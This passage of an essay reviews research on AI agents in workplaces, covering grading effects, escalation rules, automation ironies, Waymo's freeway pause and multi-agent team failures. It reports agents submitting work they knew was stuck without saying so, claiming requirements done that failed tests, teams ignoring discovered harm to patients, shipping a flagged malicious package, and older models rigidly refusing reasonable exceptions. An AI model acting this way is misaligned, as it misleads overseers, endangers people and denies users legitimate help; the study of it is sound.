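It would be easy to read these results as proof that agents can do tasks but can't hold a job together. However, a strict rule produces low scores even when an agent is good at everything. Suppose a workday has 20 duties, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of a perfect day is:

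0.98²⁰ = 0.67

This is close to Fable 5.2's score, and the calculation assumes no special weakness in coordination or finding context. Success rates multiply as they do in O-ring production, but here the multiplication comes from the grading rule. The company would still get most of the value from a day on which the agent forgot one routine request. A person who got each duty right 98% of the time would also get at least one wrong on about one day in three.

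The next table gives the success rate per duty that would produce each workday score, again assuming that duties fail independently.

| Share of workdays solved | With 10 duties | With 20 duties | With 50 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.6% | 96.4% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| 55.4% | 94.3% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 85.1% | 92.3% | 96.8% |

With 20 duties, a model that solves 20% of the workdays and one that solves 70% differ by only six percentage points in their success rate on each duty. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a special problem with glue work. A sudden rise in the score wouldn't show that a model had learned to coordinate, either, because a small reduction in ordinary mistakes would have the same effect.

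Other tests show how much results depend on the grading rule. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses pass-or-fail checks to grade projects in its AA-Briefcase benchmark, along with comparisons of quality and presentation. The projects represent several weeks of work, and the agent has to find the requirements in thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 passed a larger share of the checks than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

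The scoring rule can also make the same effect look small or large. The tasks in *WorkWorlds* have nine criteria on average. Agents passed 76.7% of criteria when they had the experts' files and 68.0% when they had everything the employee could see. If criteria failed independently, about 9% of deliverables would be perfect in the first case and 3% in the second. Having to find the files would then lower the score by 8.7 percentage points if each criterion counts separately, but by about two-thirds if only perfect deliverables count.

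Treating failures as independent is a strong assumption. An agent that averages 98% over 20 daily duties fails 0.4 duties per day. If no day has more than one failure, 60% of days are perfect. If all 20 duties fail on the same days, 98% of days are perfect. The same success rate per duty is therefore compatible with almost any share of perfect days from 60% to 98%. Failures in *ORGWorld* probably cluster to some extent, since one forgotten message to a colleague can hold up every later step of a project.

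### Designs that separate the two explanations

To find out whether agents are especially weak at glue work or just make ordinary mistakes that add up over a day, researchers have to vary one without the other. *WorkWorlds* does this for finding files. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) does something similar for information that colleagues hold. The benchmark has 101 software assignments, each in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues who know different things. The agent starts with a brief hand-off and has to learn what to build by asking colleagues and checking workplace records.

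The two best models passed about 63% of the tests that fail at first and should pass once the program is finished, but they completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Xuan then gave two models, Seed Evolving and GPT-6 Astra, the full requirements at the start. Their test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, so having to collect the requirements had clearly lowered it. However, they did not complete a larger share of the assignments.

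A model that passes 63% of tests and completes 8% of assignments behaves as if each assignment had between five and six independent tests. By that estimate, raising its pass rate to 79% should raise its completion rate to about 27%. The number of completed assignments didn't change, so most assignments probably contained at least one requirement that the models failed to implement even when they knew exactly what it was without having to ask colleagues.

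Xuan also traced individual requirements to see where agents lost them. When Claude Opus 5.5 first asked about an item, it went to the colleague responsible 93% of the time. Yet it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents did not follow up when a question had to wait. Of the requirements that agents reported as complete, 31% failed their tests. An overall score would not have shown whether an agent asked the wrong person or asked the right person and failed to follow up.

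Running an agent on the same task many times shows whether its failures are random. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tested models on 507 business workflows in areas such as retail, insurance and IT support. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 66.5% of the time on a single attempt, and in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the workflows. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every workflow, it would succeed 20 times in a row only 0.03% of the time, so it must be very reliable on nearly half of the workflows and much less reliable on the others. The open-weight model Kimi-K3 succeeded 57.4% of the time on a single attempt, but in all 20 attempts on only 17.6% of the workflows.

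If an agent always fails at the same few duties, a firm can give those to a person and leave the rest to the agent, but if the failures are scattered, somebody has to check everything. Guy's results show why it is risky to assume that every duty in a workday has the same success rate. If an agent never fails at 19 duties and succeeds at the twentieth 60% of the time, its average success rate is 98%, but it completes every duty on only 60% of days.

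*ORGWorld* could support a more direct test, since software already checks the outcomes of each workday. Researchers could give the agent each of the day's duties in a separate session, with all the information it needs. Multiplying the success rates would give the share of perfect days to expect if ordinary mistakes were the only cause of failure. If the agent got each of 20 duties right 98.2% of the time in separate sessions, those mistakes alone would explain a score of 69.6%. If it got each right 99.5% of the time, we would expect about 90% perfect days, and the difference of about 20 points would have to come from doing the duties together. Researchers could then add back the interruptions, the search for information and the dependence on colleagues one at a time to see which lowered the score.

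Giving the same workdays to people would also help. If experienced employees got through 95% of workdays without a mistake, and each day had 20 independent duties, they would get each duty right about 99.7% of the time. An agent that got each duty right 98.2% of the time would look nearly as good on any single duty, but would make about seven times as many mistakes.

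## Exceptions and the return of work to people

An agent that gets 98% of its duties right would be much easier to employ if it could recognise the other 2% and leave them to a person. Some of these will be exceptions that the people who wrote the instructions did not foresee. An agent can handle an exception itself or escalate it, which means returning the case or decision to a person.

### Why procedures cannot cover every case

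A complete contract would state what each party has to do in every possible situation. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) explain that most contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee every situation, and negotiating over the ones they do foresee is costly. People also leave some gaps on purpose. An athlete with an old injury may not ask for an injury clause, since asking would reveal the injury. Company procedures have gaps for much the same reasons.

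Silicon Continent gives the example of a construction contract that requires delivery in March but doesn't cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. The manager settles the conflict under what the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called residual decision rights, the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open. An AI system might work out a better schedule than the manager does, but it would still have no right to impose it.

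### What an agent has to do with an exception

Suppose an agent is analysing why customers leave and finds that some of the closed accounts never paid anything. The table doesn't label these as trial accounts, so the agent first has to notice that the missing payments matter. Then it has to judge whether it may exclude the accounts itself or must leave that choice to the sales manager.

If the decision isn't the agent's to make, the agent has to stop safely. Pausing an analysis does no harm, but pausing halfway through an update of customer records could leave them inconsistent. The agent also has to give the manager enough context to decide. A manager who is asked only "Should I proceed?" has to reconstruct the problem, but can answer "Of the 10,000 accounts that closed, 4,000 were free trials. Should I count them?" in a few seconds.

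### A simple rule for escalation

Suppose a review by a person costs $20 and a wrong action costs $1,000. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is the probability of error times $1,000. It should therefore escalate when:

probability of error × $1,000 > $20

probability of error > 2%

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of confidence. The agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − 20/1,000, or 98%. The paper proves that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, as long as the agent's confidence is accurate.

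This version assumes the reviewer never makes a mistake. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies agents that escalate to a more senior AI model, allows for reviewer error. If the reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, escalating costs $20 plus an expected $30 in losses, so the threshold rises from 2% to 5%.

The cost of a review also depends on how much context the agent passes on. If it passes on so little that the review takes three times as long, the review costs $60 and the threshold rises to 6%. The firm should then let the agent act in cases where it has a 5% chance of being wrong, only because it gives reviewers so little context.

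When one person supervises several agents, answering one question also delays the answers to others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search for missing information, ask for it, or carry on with work that does not depend on it. Suppose there is an even chance that the company's records define "leaving", and each search finds the definition half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds 25% of the time, but the chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so at some point asking is better. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for when to ask.

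### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on two numbers, and an agent facing an exception may know neither. Suppose it believes it has a 1% chance of being wrong when the true figure is 5%. It will act, and over 1,000 such cases its errors will cost $50,000, whereas reviewing every case would cost $20,000. Because the threshold is low, even slight overconfidence matters. If the agent overestimates its accuracy by two percentage points, it will act alone until its true chance of error reaches 4%, instead of the correct 2%.

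Real models have made much larger errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. They used these choices to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while true accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments, so checking only the average would have missed these errors.

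These were mostly small models, and all are now out of date. The experiment also showed that training can fix part of the problem. After the researchers trained one model to calculate expected costs step by step, it made the right choice practically every time, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. But the prompts included a figure for how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and when that figure was missing, the model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. A firm can estimate the figure for a routine refund from thousands of earlier refunds, but it has no such record for a case unlike any before.

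The size of the loss can be even harder to know, and the threshold is very sensitive to it.

| Loss from a wrong action | Escalate if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $100 | 20% |
| $1,000 | 2% |
| $10,000 | 0.2% |

Suppose nine errors in ten cost $100 and the tenth costs $10,000. The average loss is $1,090, so the right threshold is 1.8%. An agent that assumes the usual $100 loss will use 20% instead. The agent may lack relevant context, such as whether a deleted file was the only copy.

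### Whether agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice gaps in the information they are given. In each of 300 programming and database tasks, the researchers removed three to five necessary pieces of information, or made them vague or contradictory. The agent could get each piece back by asking a simulated colleague a specific question. Claude Opus 4.6, now several versions old, solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3% when it had to ask. On the programming tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%.

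Much of this drop occurs because the model has to find every gap in a task with several gaps. Claude found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which had 3.8 gaps each on average. If it found each gap independently, it would find all of them in about 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 40% of tasks, which is almost exactly its score. Claude was therefore considerably better at noticing a single gap than the headline result suggests.

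Many of the gaps became visible only during the work. When Claude could read the task and ask questions but not look at the database, it found 11% of the gaps, so a firm can't rely on the agent to ask all its questions at the start. In 45% of the cases that an AI judge classed as alignment failures, Claude recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. When an agent does this without telling the user, it is harder to attribute the failure to unreliability alone.

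Agents may also be less careful when they act than when asked what they would do. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action, such as deleting a file, and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models then carried out 48 of the same scenarios with simulated tools. All ten asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, such as the models having to come up with the action themselves when they had tools. Even so, a firm should not use an agent's answers to hypothetical questions to predict how often it will ask.

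When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about when to ask, they chose correctly at least 97% of the time. This is a good reason for a firm to write down the limits it can foresee, such as never permanently deleting a file without approval. The agent then doesn't have to estimate the loss in those cases.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when nobody writes the limits down. The study ran 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and with different parts missing or ambiguous, using five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs including repeats.

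| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents without a clear goal usually failed to finish, which somebody would notice. Agents that were not told the constraints finished as often as ever, but every finished task broke a rule the user cared about. These agents were not misaligned in the sense of disregarding a limit, since nobody had told them about it. The tasks also included tools that made the rules easy to break, so the 4.7% figure does not estimate how often agents respect unstated limits at work.

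Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, but they estimated how much answers could have helped. They assumed that runs in which the agent asked would then have succeeded as often as runs with complete instructions. On that assumption, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, since an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it doesn't suspect exists.

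Newer models ask more questions, though not always useful ones. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all models, 24% of questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already stated. Four models did better on the same tasks when they asked, and five did worse. However, the simulated user added details that were not in the task to 78% of its answers, so the test may understate how much a real answer would help.

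The kind of question an agent asks also affects whether it acts on the answer. When models in *DelegationBench* asked a simple permission question and received a plain yes, they went ahead 97.5% of the time. After a yes to a question about timing, they went ahead only a third of the time, presumably because "yes" doesn't settle whether to act now or later.

Earlier models had a different problem with exceptions. They followed rules that most people would bend. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues asked 303 people and a range of models from 2024 and 2025 to apply policies to awkward cases. In one, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer's shirt arrived torn. While 72.7% of people would process the return, the models refused in the vast majority of cases. In another, a friend had set a $10 limit for birthday cake flour that cost $10.01. Most people (92.3%) would buy it,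 but models usually would not. Training OpenAI models on 50 human explanations brought their decisions closer to people's, including in unrelated scenarios.

These results fit the more recent ones. The models followed their rules even when a rule suited the case badly, and carried on when they had no rule. A strict agent could still be safe if it phoned the friend about the extra cent, but the experiment only let the models grant or refuse the exception.

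Agents do stop to ask in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and the data don't show how often it should have asked but didn't.

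### What automation leaves to people

Even a perfect escalation is useful only if the person who receives it can handle the case. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this less likely. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where computers controlled normal operation and people took over when something went wrong.

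Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Operators used to get constant practice from controlling the plant all day, but now they mostly watch, and their skills deteriorate. Yet the job requires more skill than before, because when operators have to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant.

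People also need time to understand a process before they take it over. Operators of manual plants would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer has no such period. A data scientist who receives a half-finished analysis from an agent is in a similar position, but can usually take time to catch up, which a reactor operator may not be able to do.

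Written procedures cannot fill the gap either. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover. She also observed that people cannot keep watching for rare faults for more than about half an hour, a limit that matters for anyone reviewing agents' work.

Bainbridge also feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. In a recent experiment by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz, which is evidence for this concern. But the experiment studied people learning something new, so it doesn't show whether experienced workers lose skills they already have, or how slowly they take over from an agent.

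Anthropic's data suggest that experienced users at least keep paying attention. They let Claude Code work without having to approve each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many of them presumably learned to program before agents existed, so they may be relying on old skills, as Bainbridge's operators did.

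Bainbridge's argument is strongest when each person rarely handles exceptions. Suppose 100 support workers each get one difficult case a day among many routine ones. If AI takes the routine cases and the firm keeps ten workers for the difficult ones, each gets ten difficult cases a day. They may well become better at them, as Bainbridge allowed for operators who deal with frequent alarms. If AI then improves until each worker gets one difficult case a month, they lose that practice. For this reason, she thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

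Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so they should teach general strategies. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to correct. An AI agent creates the same problem when it fills every gap with a plausible guess and delivers a tidy report.

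### A firm that found switching too costly

Having people take over from AI can be hard to coordinate even when staff have kept their skills. Silicon Continent reports that at the customer service firm in Hangzhou, delicate moments could come up at any point in a conversation, and a senior manager said the "coordination cost would be too high" if the work had to switch to staff each time.

For example, suppose a six-minute conversation has four minutes of routine questions and three delicate moments that take two minutes in total. If AI handles the routine questions, it saves four minutes of staff time. But if an employee needs a minute and a half to catch up before each delicate moment, that adds four and a half minutes, and the firm would save half a minute by having the employee handle the whole conversation. If the delicate moments all came at the end, the employee would need to catch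 up only once, and using AI would save two and a half minutes.

This is one manager's account, reported by a co-author of the theory it supports, and it includes no figures for cost or quality. A live conversation is also an especially hard case, because the customer is waiting while the employee catches up. With email, the employee could read a good summary first, and one person could handle several customers' exceptions in a row.

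### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much better safety record than human drivers, but they have had serious trouble with exceptions. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones. One car also tried to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

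Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Safety problems had already led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California once that year, Potter notes.

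Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

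The safety record and the ban are compatible, because rare situations barely affect an average over all miles. Suppose construction zones made up one mile in a thousand, and Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers there but had 82% fewer injury crashes everywhere else. They would still have 81% fewer injury crashes overall. These numbers are invented, and the cars may be far less dangerous in construction zones.

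The case also shows that stopping safely is a separate skill. An agent that is unsure about a customer table can wait for an answer, but a car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new danger. Bainbridge made the same distinction between plants that can simply shut down and aircraft, which someone or something has to keep flying. A car therefore has to recognise a closure early enough to leave the freeway or change lanes.

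To judge how well Waymo handles these exceptions, regulators would need to know how many closures its cars encountered, how many they entered, and how often human drivers enter them. Entering ten closures would be alarming if the cars had encountered only a hundred, but might be better than human drivers manage if they had encountered a hundred thousand.

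## Coordination and responsibility in teams of agents

When an agent working alone finds that some closed accounts never paid anything, it can decide how to count them or ask the sales manager. An agent in a team may instead assume that another agent will deal with it. If every agent assumes this, nobody asks the manager, and the report counts trial accounts as lost customers even though one agent saw the problem.

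### How a team divides a job

In a common arrangement, a coordinator splits the job, specialists each do one part, and the coordinator or another agent joins the parts. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, several other agents look for information in parallel, and the lead agent combines their findings. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the software developer Willison, the advantage is that each agent explores one aspect of the question within its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and passes on only what matters most.

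But a team also loses information when its agents pass on less. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single agent keeps one continuous record of its work, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. These losses multiply like task qualities in O-ring production. If the coordinator passes on each of ten conditions in the sales manager's request 95% of the time, all ten get through only about 60% of the time.

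A team of agents doing the data scientist's job could lose information at each handoff. The coordinator might leave the rule about trial accounts out of its instructions to the agent that fetches the data, because the rule seems to belong to the analysis. The fetching agent might notice the accounts that never paid, but deliver the table exactly as requested. The analysing agent then gets a table with no payment records, and the writing agent gets only a number. Each agent completes its subtask, but none checks whether the finished report answers the manager's question.

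A better message could prevent the first of these losses. The final check is missing because no agent is responsible for it, and that can remain true even when every agent has access to every file. Social psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when members of a group leave to others a problem that each would have dealt with alone. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in bystanders to emergencies in 1968.

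### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens to AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

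No program can meet both goals. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost is at least:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A program that keeps to the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss half of the sepsis cases even if every patient it treated had sepsis. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and the safety score (the share of sepsis cases caught) shows which they chose.

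In the single-agent condition, one coding agent wrote the whole program. The team had nine agents running on the same model, with one as project manager and eight as coders. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could all open the shared files and run the complete program, but they couldn't message each other. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

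A second task was to write a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles. At most 5% of the recommended articles could be misinformation, and together they had to attract at least five million views. These goals also conflicted, because the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. The safety score for this task is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

The next table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was than the single agent's.

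| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

With Mythos Preview, the team's program missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's program did, but the same model had the smallest gap between team and single agent on the news recommender. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only five models, all from one developer, and all five now have successors.

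A low safety score may not mean misaligned behaviour, since a team that keeps to the budget is following one of its instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because it could see the whole problem when it chose. That seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal. But we can't tell from the score alone whether a team weighed lives against money or never checked how its program affected patients.

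### How much diffusion of responsibility explains

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcript of each run and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any agent discovered that the program was harming patients, and, if so, whether any agent tried to fix it. On average across the five models, at least one agent in the ordinary team discovered harm in 27% of sepsis runs. If each of the nine agents had the same independent chance of discovering it, that chance would be about 3%.

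The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups remains among cases that behaved alike. They first estimated the single agent's average lead over the team, allowing for differences between models, then accounted for the three behaviours one after another.

| Accounting for | Single agent's lead on sepsis, in percentage points |
|---|---|
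| Model only | 24.1 |
| Model and testing | 18.4 |
| Model, testing and discovery | 16.8 |
| Model, testing, discovery and attempted fixes | 3.9 |

share explained = (24.1 − 3.9) ÷ 24.1 = 84%

The remaining 3.9 points are not statistically significant. Most of the fall is in the last row, which suggests that noticing harm does little good unless someone acts on it. Attempting a fix was associated with a safety score 35.8 points higher, other things being equal. Agents in teams more often ignored a problem they had found, argued that it didn't need fixing, or left it to another agent.

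The 84% is not a causal estimate. The researchers randomly assigned runs to a single agent or a team, but they didn't assign the testing and fixing. An agent that was more concerned about patients in a particular run might both test more and write a more cautious program, and the analysis would then overstate the effect of testing. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final result before it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The 84% is pooled across models, and the results varied between them. The three behaviours explained 79% of the gap for Mythos Preview and 56% for Opus 4.7, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 had hardly any gap to explain.

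On the news recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Agents in the ordinary team discovered harm in 7% of runs, so they rarely had the chance to ignore it. Some of the gap may come from the design of the programs. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an earlier version of the task, single agents mostly combined an AI model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while most teams used the predictions alone. A program without such safeguards can recommend more misinformation even if no agent noticed the harm and ignored it.

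### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the team. In one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document describing the whole system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows the average improvement over the ordinary team, in percentage points.

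| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Combining the lead and the specification was the most reliable remedy. Together they brought the sepsis teams up to the single agent's level, and brought the recommender teams within a few points of it for every model except Opus 4.6. The lead alone barely helped on the recommender. The two seem to work in different ways. With a lead, teams tested their sepsis program more and fixed more of the problems they found. The specification hardly changed how much teams tested or fixed, so it probably helped by making the coders more cautious in their own parts.

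Peer review did not reliably close the gap. It made little difference whether the reviewers were fellow coders, the manager, or separate agents, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every coder personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, and neither did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. That requirement is useless if nobody has run the program and found a concern to report. The effects of the group chat varied widely. On the sepsis task, it raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.

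Authority may matter because the coders had a good reason not to intervene. Developers train agents to keep to their instructions, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' files whenever it disagrees with them could do a lot of damage. The same restraint should keep the data scientist's agent out of the payroll records. A safety lead doesn't face this conflict because its assignment includes repairing other coders' work.

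A higher safety score also means a more expensive program. With a safety lead, Mythos Preview's team scored 19 points higher than the single agent on the sepsis task, and a hospital that had to stay within its budget might find the team's program too cautious. The experiment shows that one agent with authority can move a team towards the priority it is responsible for. A lead in charge of costs might have moved the team the other way, but the researchers did not test this.

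They did try the remedies on a different kind of work, writing consulting proposals. Opus 4.1's teams again scored worse than the single agent, this time on a scale of ethical conduct. An independent ethics lead alone raised the teams' score above the single agent's, and adding a specification raised it further. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps between teams and the single agent, but the other models' gaps were smaller.

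### Objections that a team ignores

Shen and colleagues had designed that consulting task to test whether teams of agents follow the rules their developer trained them on. They based its ten scenarios on conduct for which US regulators had penalised companies, such as raising a bank's profits through discriminatory lending. Proposals from a single Opus 4.1 agent scored 2.92 points higher than those from teams on a seven-point scale for adherence to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Single agents refused the work more often, which explained part of the difference, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who didn't know where the proposals came from also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

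Shen and colleagues found that agents in these teams with a narrow assignment, such as financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all. Agents with a broader role raised concerns by email, but their teammates ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. This differs from diffusion of responsibility because some agents did take responsibility and the rest of the team continued without them. A team can keep working after one agent objects, whereas a job assigned to a single agent stops if that agent refuses.

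Reviewers also gave in too easily. In one run on the news task, a coder proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

Newer models did not remove the problem for good. With Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues then found gaps of 35 points or more on the sepsis task with three later models. Their teams had a different structure, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the models.

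Shen and colleagues found no comparable overall gap with two OpenAI models, but this is weak evidence that other developers' models don't have such a gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini often couldn't send the other agents an email in the right format.

Not every failure in a team of agents is a failure of responsibility. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in 1,642 records of agent teams at work. They attributed 44.2% of the failures to the design of the system, 32.3% to "inter-agent misalignment", meaning failures of coordination between agents, and 23.5% to poor verification. Such misalignment need not involve any agent disregarding its user's wishes. These shares don't show how often teams fail, or whether a single agent would have avoided the same failures. The models studied are also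 old, so the proportions may have changed.

### Agents that work for different people

The agents in these teams had a common goal. Agents that represent different people or companies may also have reasons to withhold information. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own files and principal. The scenarios ranged from legal work, where the agents wanted the same result, to price negotiations, where they didn't.

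The failures fell into 20 kinds, in four groups: finding and using the right colleague, keeping a consistent picture of the facts, verifying claims, and acting properly towards their principal. Agents often contacted a colleague only if the task instructions explicitly identified that colleague as having a missing document. Some reports described a document as not provided when another agent had it and nobody had asked that agent for it. In one software release, a security agent flagged a malicious package, and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.

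Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. If the data team's agent said there were no trial accounts in the table, the others would presumably have believed it. The study covers several model families, but it relied heavily on AI to label the runs. It was also designed to show which failures occur, not how common they are.

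Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured how much worse the results get. They gave several users either one agent each or a single shared coordinator. The users' requests competed for a limited resource, such as a computing budget or clinic appointments. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
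|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

In a fourth setting, a group order or booking, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

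The computing budget gives the clearest sign of agents leaving work to others. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen, or about 2.6 and 1.6 active agents per team. The larger teams had different jobs to do, which may account for some of the drop. Adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. When instructed to rank jobs by value, this lead agent outperformed the single coordinator in groups of four and eight users.

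In the clinic, teams often failed because agents did not act on information they had. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team missed an urgent patient whose details had come in over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Messages between agents did not help, and Opus 5's agents did better without them (81.0% compared with 69.5%, counting only the runs that teams with and without messages both completed). Firmer instructions about booking and follow-up raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%.

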